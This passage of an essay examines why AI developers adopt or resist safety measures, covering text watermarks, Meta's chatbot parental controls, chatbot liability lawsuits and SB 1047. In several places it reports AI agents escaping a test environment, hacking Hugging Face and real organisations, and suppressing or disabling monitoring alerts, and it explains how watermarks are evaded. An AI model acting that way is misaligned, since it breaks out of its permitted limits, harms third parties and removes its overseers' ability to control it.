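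Their study can't show whether manufacturers made safer planes after 1994, because the researchers deliberately held design constant by looking at aircraft that had left the factory 18 years earlier. It therefore provides evidence about pilots, but almost none about why manufacturers accept or refuse a fix. The researchers also warn against assuming that buyers of other products would respond like pilots, who have a lot of safety information and are closely regulated. In *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), Garber likewise expects the effects of liability to vary substantially between industries.

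Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that rising liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. By 1993, Sontag says, kits were outselling finished planes by more than two to one, partly because a kit seller can argue that the customer is the manufacturer.

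Recessions, the end of a tax credit and a glut of used planes also hurt sales, so liability doesn't explain the whole 90% drop. But if even part of the argument is right, liability can delay safer products by raising the price of every new plane, which keeps customers flying old ones, even if no one at the company fears an admission of fault.

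## AI developers and the fear of losing users

Some AI safety measures mainly protect people other than the user, whereas a safer table saw protects its buyer. Such a measure might help a teacher find out whether a student wrote an essay, or help a parent keep a child away from a chatbot. Users may see it as a nuisance, and they can usually switch to another chatbot within minutes.

A developer may turn down one of these measures because it fears losing users to a rival or alarming them. Or its executives may believe that people should be free to use the product as they like, and refuse the measure even if it would not lose them any users. OpenAI's delay over a text watermark and Meta's refusal of parental controls show how hard it is to tell these reasons apart.

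### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It usually has several good candidates and picks among them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. A watermark uses many such choices to leave a pattern that readers can't see:

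1. The model works out which words could come next and how likely each one is.
2. A formula combines a secret key with the last few words of the text to produce a number that looks random.
3. That number settles the choice among the likely words. It doesn't make the model use a word it wouldn't have considered anyway.
4. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates the numbers and counts how often the text contains the words they would have selected.

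Suppose a passage contains 100 choices between two equally good words. Unwatermarked text will match the key about 50 times by luck, while watermarked text will match it all 100 times. If editing scrambles half of the choices, the watermarked text will still match about 75 times. Unwatermarked text would match at least that often in only about one in 3.5 million passages.

Short passages are much harder to judge. With only ten choices, half of them scrambled, a watermarked passage might match eight times, but about one in 18 unmarked passages would match at least that often. There are also few choices to watermark where only one word is right, as in a sum or much computer code.

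If the formula uses the previous four words, editing one word can spoil five choices, its own and the next four. Replacing a tenth of the words at random would then leave about 59% of the choices intact (0.9⁵), and replacing a quarter would leave about 24% (0.75⁵).

OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, the watermark it launched in October 2026, show a similar weakness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* gives these results:

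| Text tested | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology passages of 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology passages of 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Text before editing | about 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of the text replaced | 17% |

A watermark costs very little to run. Anthropic says that its version adds no tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. Google DeepMind developed the technique Anthropic uses. When it tested the technique on some of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not change significantly. However, a watermark does disadvantage users who want text that nobody can trace to an AI.

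### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been debating for about two years whether to release a watermark for ChatGPT's text. The watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to internal documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*. It had been ready for about a year, and one person familiar with it told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button," as quoted by OODA Loop.

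OpenAI surveyed people about AI detection in April 2023, according to a newspaper report quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

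These answers are consistent because a watermark can be popular with the public and still be bad for business. Most of the benefit goes to people who read the text, while any embarrassment falls on the person who used ChatGPT to write it.

Some of the 30% of users who said they would use ChatGPT less might have cut back only a little. If they had previously used it as much as other users, on average, and each cut back by a fifth, total use would have fallen by about 6%. That would still have been a large loss from a feature that cost almost nothing to run. Users were also asked to suppose that a rival had no watermark, so their answers are evidence about competition but offer little evidence of what they would do if every chatbot had one.

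Willison thought competition was a good reason not to watermark ChatGPT's text. Anyone determined to cheat could use another company's model, so a watermark on ChatGPT alone would drive customers away without preventing much cheating. It also wouldn't attract new customers, since students would have no reason to prefer a model whose essays were easier to detect.

OpenAI's update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gave different reasons and didn't mention losing users. It said that the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that users could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write in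 English.

The risk of evasion probably wasn't the deciding reason. OpenAI had already begun attaching signed records of origin to its images, even though it acknowledged that people could remove them.

The risk of false accusations was a better reason to treat text differently from images. A cryptographic signature on an image doesn't appear by chance, but some human writing will happen to match a watermark. The 99.9% figure measures how well the tool finds ChatGPT's text, not how often it would flag human writing. If the tool wrongly flagged one human essay in 10,000, and schools checked ten million of them, it would implicate 1,000 innocent students. OpenAI made the same general point about total errors in large volumes of text.

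This concern overlaps with the commercial one. A student who fears a false accusation, or a non-native speaker who fears stigma, has a reason to use a different chatbot. OpenAI could sincerely have wanted both to protect these users and to keep them. But their fear doesn't quite fit the idea that a safety fix reminds buyers of an existing danger, because the watermark itself would have created the risk.

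OpenAI had previously offered a tool meant to recognise AI-written text without a watermark, but withdrew it in July 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough, according to TechSpot. So the company didn't object in principle to helping teachers catch students who cheated. That tool was meant to recognise AI writing in general, so students could not escape it just by leaving ChatGPT, whereas a watermark would have marked only OpenAI's own text. This difference is consistent with a fear of losing users to rivals, though the first tool's failure would also have been a reason for caution about releasing a second.

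The surveys and the internal debate show that people at OpenAI worried about losing users, but the company also had a serious technical objection, so this worry may not have decided the matter.

### What happened when the law required marks

The European Union has since changed the choice that OpenAI faced. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required developers to make AI-generated text detectable, with an exception for very short text, as Information Age explains. Models launched before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to a code of practice that explains how to meet the requirement.

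A developer worried mainly about rivals should accept this law but use the watermark only where the law applies, because elsewhere its rivals can still do without one.

OpenAI added invisible watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July. On 5 October it extended watermarking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The text watermark is not a worldwide default, but business customers and others who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can turn it on for selected models anywhere.

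This is good evidence that competition matters to OpenAI, but there is another plausible reason for a limited launch. The company says it wants to learn from real use, and the detection rates suggest that it still has a lot to learn. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to the detector, and that it cites the watermark's limitations as one reason. Restricting the detector also makes the watermark less threatening to users, since teachers can't use it to check students' work.

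Anthropic added its own watermark to text from new Claude models worldwide. It said it did this because of the European law and had no lasting way to limit the watermark by region, but would keep looking at alternatives. It also said it would let outsiders check text for the watermark. This put its customers in much the same position that OpenAI's survey had described, at least outside Europe, where rivals had no legal duty to mark text.

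Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over Anthropic's new AI watermark, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting. Business Insider interviewed four former subscribers, including Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy. He worried that a mark might remain on original writing that Claude had only translated or checked for spelling, and said he was moving to Cursor and Grok 4.6 for programming, according to a Chinese account of the interviews, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026).

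Gizmodo says that some other users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect that AI had done work a person was supposed to do. But in *RIP Claude* (2026), the management writer who blogs at Rands in Repose was angry for nearly the opposite reason. He used Claude for research and editing but wrote his own prose, and he didn't want a watermark to suggest that Claude had written it. He didn't object to Anthropic marking the code that Claude wrote for him.

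Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects a few commas in an essay, those corrections may be too few to detect. But a translation carries the watermark throughout, and a detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Some users therefore had reason to fear a misleading result, though people who only wanted their grammar checked probably did not.

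Anthropic said it had seen no increase in cancellations since announcing the watermark. The company had an incentive to play down any losses, and outsiders can't check its subscription records. But dozens of posts are very weak evidence that users left en masse, given that the company had 300,000 business customers by September 2025. If Anthropic's account is right, users may be much less willing to leave over a watermark than OpenAI's survey suggested. Or they may have stayed because the other large developers had signed the same code and would soon be marking text too.

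Google's conduct counts against the idea that competition makes watermarks impractical. When the story about OpenAI's unreleased watermark broke in 2024, Google was already known for a similar method and had tested it on Gemini users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built the system into Gemini and released text-watermarking code for others to use. The ratings in Google's test showed that watermarking didn't make answers noticeably worse, but the test didn't measure whether people would have stayed with Gemini if a teacher or employer could easily check for the watermark.

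### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

The records about Meta come from a lawsuit that New Mexico filed in December 2023, accusing the company of failing to protect minors from harassment by adults on its platforms. Internal messages about AI chatbots became public in the case on 26 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, the filing alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved giving minors access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions.

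Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" (Meta's generative AI features), but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". It adds that Zuckerberg rejected the controls even though he opposed "explicit" conversations between the chatbots and minors. A summary of an internal meeting reportedly cited "choice and non-censorship".

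Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Any documents released through a lawsuit may be selective. The message about parental controls is also indirect, because one employee is reporting what the AI group's leaders said Zuckerberg had decided. It is reasonable evidence that Meta refused the controls, but it gives no reason why.

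The phrase about choice suggests a belief about what users should be free to do. That belief could explain permissive rules for adults, but it doesn't explain the refusal of parental controls well, because they would have limited teenagers while giving parents a choice they lacked. Zuckerberg also accepted some limits for minors, since he opposed explicit conversations. He may have sincerely believed in choice but applied the principle unevenly, or he may have used the word to make a commercial decision more presentable.

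With parental controls, each parent who turned off Meta's chatbots would have removed a teenage user, even if no rival existed and nobody became more alarmed. Offering the controls might also have made other parents wonder why they needed them. But Meta says parents could already see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, so the subject wasn't entirely hidden from them. Teenagers could also have switched to a competing chatbot, although nothing in the published messages shows that Meta's leaders considered this.

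Meta later changed its position. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots could take part in fantasy sex conversations with minors and that Zuckerberg had wanted looser restrictions. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young people. That August, internal documents with disturbing examples of permitted chatbot behaviour became public, and Meta said it had removed the examples. In October it announced new tools for parents, and in January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until an updated version was ready.

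Meta gave up more teenage use with the January pause than it would have with a parental switch, because the pause also applied to families who would have left the chatbots on. Fear of rivals can't easily explain this, since teenagers could still use other companies' chatbots. Fear of alarming parents fits somewhat better, because newspapers had already told parents about the hazard and Meta had less to lose by acknowledging it. But the New Mexico trial was due to begin the following month, which gave Meta a strong legal reason to act, whatever its earlier motive had been.

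In August 2026 Meta settled claims by state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls the settlement a landmark and says that many of the claims it resolved resemble ones that states have since brought against OpenAI. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to end the expense and publicity, so the settlement isn't evidence of why Meta had turned down parental controls.

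### Safety as a selling point

Two AI developers have publicised dangerous incidents involving their own models, which suggests that developers don't generally fear alarming their users. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In August OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had less choice about going public, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

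Publishing such findings may harm an AI developer less than it would harm a maker of power tools. A report that a model broke into a company's computers suggests that the model is good at difficult technical work, whereas a report that a saw cut off someone's finger doesn't suggest that the saw cuts wood especially well. Some customers will want that technical skill, particularly if they think the danger falls mainly on other people. Candour can also earn trust, which matters to a business about to give a model access to its files.

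Safety should sell best when it protects the person choosing the product. A business choosing a model has good reason to pay for protection against leaks and unauthorised actions. But a student gains nothing from a watermark on an AI-written essay, and a teenager may see parental controls mainly as an obstacle. A developer can sincerely advertise its safety to businesses and still resist measures that would annoy students and teenagers.

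Parents also matter, because they may forbid or pay for a product that their children use. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. Bernard and Hendrix write that the complaints accuse the company of maintaining a façade of safety. The states cite as examples its non-profit status, a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app.

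These are only allegations, but they rest on the assumption that families care about safety and that OpenAI knew it. They also give developers a reason to be careful about advertising safety, because people who later sue a company can compare its promises with the facts. A developer that says little about safety may therefore be more worried about how its lawyers will react than how its customers will, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

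## AI developers and the fear of admitting fault

The liability motive is strongest when many old units stay in use after a fix. This happens less with AI than with vans or saws, because most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore update or withdraw a hosted model for all its users at once, without a recall.

If the hypothetical firm with $60 million a year in claims offered a hosted chatbot, every user would get the fix, so one that worked fully would save the whole $60 million in the first year. The fix could raise the cost only of claims from people already hurt. If two years' worth of those claims were unresolved, and the fix raised the plaintiffs' win rate from 30% to 40%, the firm would pay a one-time extra $40 million. It would come out about $20 million ahead in the first year, whereas the same firm selling a physical product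 lost $8.4 million. A fix that prevented only half of the injuries would pay for itself in 16 months.

Rule 407 also works well for hosted models. It keeps a fix from the jury only if the fix came after the plaintiff's injury, and once an update has replaced the old version everywhere, that version can't hurt anyone else. But California lets jurors hear about later fixes in strict liability cases, and OpenAI faces many of its private lawsuits there. Bernard and Hendrix report that by October 2026 one advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts and was adding four more.

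Developers often keep an earlier model running for businesses that have built software on it, and a safeguard in the newest model doesn't protect people who use the earlier one.

Updates can also strengthen the liability motive, because they make it easier to prove that a safer design was possible. Henry Cook thought Chrysler would need 32 weeks to put a better latch into production, but an AI developer that adds a safeguard within weeks of a lawsuit will struggle to argue that it couldn't have added it a few months earlier.

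Developers also test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, so they may know about a hazard before it hurts anyone. The judges in the *Jimenez* appeal asked what Chrysler knew when it sold the van. In a similar case against an AI developer, the plaintiff could use the developer's test results to show that it knew about the hazard when it released the model.

### Models that nobody can recall

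Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't update those copies or take them back, and often doesn't know who has them.

The installed base is a problem for these open-weight models too. Chrysler could write to its minivan owners and offer them a new latch, but a developer may not know who has copies of its model. If it adds a safeguard to version two, copies of version one will stay in circulation without it. Someone later hurt by one of those copies could cite version two's safeguard as evidence against the developer, and Rule 407 wouldn't exclude that evidence because the fix came before the injury.

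There are reasons to expect fewer successful claims over open-weight models, though. Users can retrain a model or remove its safeguards, so the developer can blame whoever changed it. Another company may have been running the model when the injury happened. Developers usually give the weights away, so it is less clear that they have sold a product. People also tend to replace a model much sooner than they replace a minivan, since a better one may be free.

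The liability motive is probably stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but the best-known lawsuits don't test this because they involve Character.AI and ChatGPT, which are both hosted.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had provided computing and later licensed the company's technology.

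She objected both to what the characters had said to her son and to the app's design. According to her complaint, the app didn't confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The company had also programmed the characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims.

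In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. She treated the company's chatbot app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. A Florida state court had drawn a similar line in a case about the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash. Conway also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

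Under this distinction, an age check or a parental switch is a product feature, whereas the way a model talks is closer to expression. A developer that feared lawsuits might therefore prefer quietly retraining its model to adding a visible control.

The case also shows how a company's own caution can be used as evidence against it. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google cited its safety and fairness policies when it refused to let the two founders, then its engineers, release an earlier chatbot. Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway cited those warnings among the allegations that the defendants knew of the risks, and she concluded that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care.

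Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling is little evidence of what happened. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered the case. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, and in March 2026 it was still unclear whether they would extend strict liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits, but thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

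### The families' suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included self-harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents claim strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. They asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. Families who sued in November 2025 also wanted ChatGPT to end such conversations, and to alert an emergency contact when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

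OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT and cited its terms, which forbid teenagers to use the product without a parent's or guardian's consent (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, 2025). It also argued that he had ignored several requests to seek help (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in an email quoted by Gizmodo that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

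Saw makers also blamed careless users. This defence has a practical advantage for OpenAI, because the company doesn't have to claim that better safeguards were impossible. If it did, the Raine family's lawyers could respond with evidence of the safeguards it added later. But the Raines are suing in California, so they may be able to use that evidence to support their strict liability claims anyway.

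### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global*, 2026). The state alleges that the free version has no age verification and that OpenAI doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. Even when the accounts are linked, OpenAI notifies parents only in "limited situations", according to the state's claims as reported by the television station KION.

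Firms worried about liability usually fear that a fix will be used to attack the older product, but Florida is attacking the parental controls themselves. The nearest parallel is the aircraft maker that moved its landing-gear controls and then faced a claim that the new position had confused the pilot. OpenAI cites its fixes in its defence. It told the station KRDO that it had built a more protective version for minors and a tool that predicts users' ages, and that it had given parents ways to monitor their children's use.

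The eight states that sued OpenAI over its safety claims on 14 October 2026 allege insufficient testing, guardrails that users can easily get round, and a failure to properly check whether users are children. Some of the conduct may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports the states' argument that adding safeguards doesn't establish that the chatbot is now safe enough. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, again pointed to the safeguards, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said that no system was perfect (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

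California's lawsuit *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns OpenAI's research more than its products. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without adequate monitoring, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it deliberately left out or removed protections it uses in its public models. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. California wants the court to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments, as Engadget reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

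OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A manufacturer makes a similar argument when it says that no competitor offered the safety feature either. OpenAI also said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The penalties California is seeking look small. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count many more violations if it also penalised misleading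 statements to customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably worry the company more. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Whether lawsuits delayed the fixes or prompted them

OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after the Raines sued it and asked for such controls. On 2 September 2025 it promised stronger protection for teenagers, and that week it said parents would soon be able to get an alert if the system detected that their child was in acute distress (Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025)). It released the controls at the end of September. OpenAI would hardly have announced them so soon after the lawsuit if its main fear had been that a fix would look like an admission of fault.

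Besides the lawsuit, OpenAI faced pressure from state officials. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general had warned it and other technology companies about children's use of chatbots. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence than most because they oversaw OpenAI and were discussing its planned restructuring with the company. They met its lawyers the same week it announced the new protections.

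Character.AI also acted after the harm had become known. Its app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, six months after Sewell's death. Garcia sued that October. A year later, five months after Conway's ruling, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, an expensive measure for a company with so many young users.

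In both cases, lawsuits seem to have prompted fixes more than they delayed them, as Mueller and Kirkpatrick would predict. This also fits the incentives of developers who host their own models.

But we can infer little from the timing about what happened before anyone sued. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years without parental controls. OpenAI may have worried that adding them would imply that children were already at risk, or it may have given the idea too little attention. It may also have been reluctant to lose teenage users, which is one possible reason Meta refused similar controls.

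The best evidence would be a document in which a lawyer advised an AI developer against a safeguard because of how it would look in court, but none seems to be public. Several such documents from the tobacco industry became public, but only after years of litigation. Most of the suits against OpenAI are much newer, and companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence that no lawyer gave this advice.

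### Whether ignorance pays

Fear of liability might also stop a developer from looking for hazards. Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American law rewards this kind of ignorance when harm is slow to appear.

To hold a manufacturer liable, someone who develops cancer decades after using its chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical caused it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, victims and the government probably won't either, and the manufacturer can generally avoid liability. If it does the research and finds a danger, it gives plaintiffs vital evidence. Courts don't reliably grant immunity even to manufacturers with exemplary testing programmes. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

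Her complaint is about ignorance that a company could remedy with a reasonable amount of research, not about questions that science can't answer at all. Researchers can't ethically feed a suspected poison to people, for example, so some doubt about its effects will remain however much a company spends.

She notes that her argument may not apply when harm appears immediately, because the cause is then much easier to establish. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a product has a 30% chance of having a hazard that will do $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the hazard after half of the harm had happened, in time to prevent the rest, but would let victims prove their claims for the first half. Without the test, victims could prove 2% of the harm if it were slow and hard to trace, or 80% if it were immediate and obvious.

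| Kind of harm | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and hard to trace | $0.6 million | $16 million |
| Immediate and obvious | $24 million | $16 million |

A company that cares only about money would skip the test in the first case and pay for it in the second.

Wagner (2004) later extended the argument to regulation, arguing that a company that reports a possible harm may bring more rules on itself. In the abstract of *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024), she adds that many corporations have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling research on their products.

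AI developers routinely publish system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and known hazards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported dangerous incidents involving their own agents. If her argument fully applied to AI, developers would publish very little about what their models do wrong.

OpenAI's openness has exposed it to legal action. It announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Thirteen days later the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe. The eight states that sued in October cited OpenAI's admissions about the incident, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that the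 company should have foreseen the attack.

OpenAI still kept publishing safety findings. In early October, it reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, when the eight states had already used its disclosures against it, the company published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. A company strictly following Wagner's logic would have stopped publishing by then. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites both reports, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

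Part of the explanation may be that Wagner's argument is weakest for hacks, which victims can usually detect and trace. In this case, Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI explained it. Publishing can also bring commercial benefits, such as the trust of business customers.

The argument fits the other incidents better, because outsiders may never learn that an agent escaped a test unless the developer tells them. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead supplied mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegation is true, the company was willing to disclose the number of incidents but not the details that would help someone sue.

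Wagner's argument should apply most strongly to slow psychological harm. If a person becomes dependent on a chatbot or develops delusions over several months, it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot, and the wrongful-death cases will probably depend on this question of causation. A developer has the conversation records that researchers would need, but if it studied them and found a link, it could be giving evidence to thousands of plaintiffs.

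In late 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported measurable reductions in inappropriate responses during sensitive conversations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Reporting an improvement implies that the earlier model did worse, but a count of bad responses is less risky for OpenAI than a study of whether those responses made people ill.

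### Protecting disclosures from use in court

Rule 407 encourages repairs after an accident but doesn't protect a company that looks for hazards before anyone is hurt. Edward Imwinkelried and James McCall, two legal scholars whom Givelber quotes, proposed in 1999 that the law of evidence should protect safety research too. They thought cigarette makers' scientists might have developed a safer product if the companies hadn't feared having to disclose bad results.

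Wagner proposes making manufacturers legally responsible for basic testing, which would put more pressure on companies that don't test and give them less to gain from ignorance.

A rule like the one Imwinkelried and McCall wanted could prevent plaintiffs from using an AI developer's system card or incident report to prove that its model was defective. Developers would then have less reason to make these documents vague. But plaintiffs would lose some of their best evidence, because outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's internal tests. A compromise would exclude the report itself but let plaintiffs demand the underlying records and prove the same facts from those, though this would probably reassure developers much less.

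Such a rule would also have to deal with claims of deception. California and the eight states compare what OpenAI promised about safety with what it later reported. If a court couldn't consider the reports, a developer could make false promises in its advertising and then protect itself by admitting the truth in a technical document.

Another approach is to offer immunity in return for disclosure. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published technical documentation about their models. It would apply when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, on the theory that they can read the documentation and judge the risks. It would not have affected the Raine or Garcia cases, in which the users were teenagers.

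A limit on how long developers can be sued over a model, like the one Congress set for aircraft makers in 1994, would do little for hosted models, since developers can replace old versions themselves. It could matter more for open-weight models, because a developer would have less to fear from publishing a safer version two if it knew its liability for version one would end after a few years. After that, however, people hurt by remaining copies of version one could sue only whoever was running them.

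## AI developers, further regulation and control over their models

Lawmakers have mostly asked AI developers to do things the larger ones say they already do, such as writing and publishing a safety plan for their most powerful models. The direct cost of complying should be small. Developers have fought some of these laws anyway, though in September 2026 OpenAI began asking for mandatory national rules.

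### What developers disliked about SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model and keeping it from causing a catastrophe. Early versions of the bill would also have created a state agency to issue guidance on these plans, and would have let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

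At least one developer thought the bill's main requirement was cheap to meet. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the state Assembly that most leading companies already had the kind of plan the bill required. From experience with its own plan, Anthropic considered the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a model the bill covered.

Several companies and trade groups put their objections in writing. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's letter from June, and OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener in August. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), joined a coalition against the bill, and NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) asked the governor to reject it. Their main objections fit different motives:

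| Objection | Made by | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies may prescribe the wrong safety methods | Anthropic | Control |
| Three days is too short a deadline for reporting an incident | Anthropic | Cost |
| Nobody has agreed on benchmarks for the required tests | Meta | A poor fix |
| The obligations on open-source developers are unrealistic | Meta | Cost |
| The federal government should regulate frontier models, not the states | OpenAI | Precedent |
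| The bill regulates how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them | NetChoice | Control |
| The bill makes only developers liable | SIIA | Liability |

The coalition in the last entry was objecting to a new legal burden, which is different from fearing that a fix will look like an admission of fault. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI raised that fear in its letters.

Anthropic's two letters are the best evidence for the control motive, because the bill changed between them. In July the company did not support the bill. It wanted lawmakers to drop the proposed agency and to require a safety plan without prescribing its contents. The legislature then dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Its remaining concerns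 were largely about officials influencing audits and the attorney general seeking court orders before any harm occurred.

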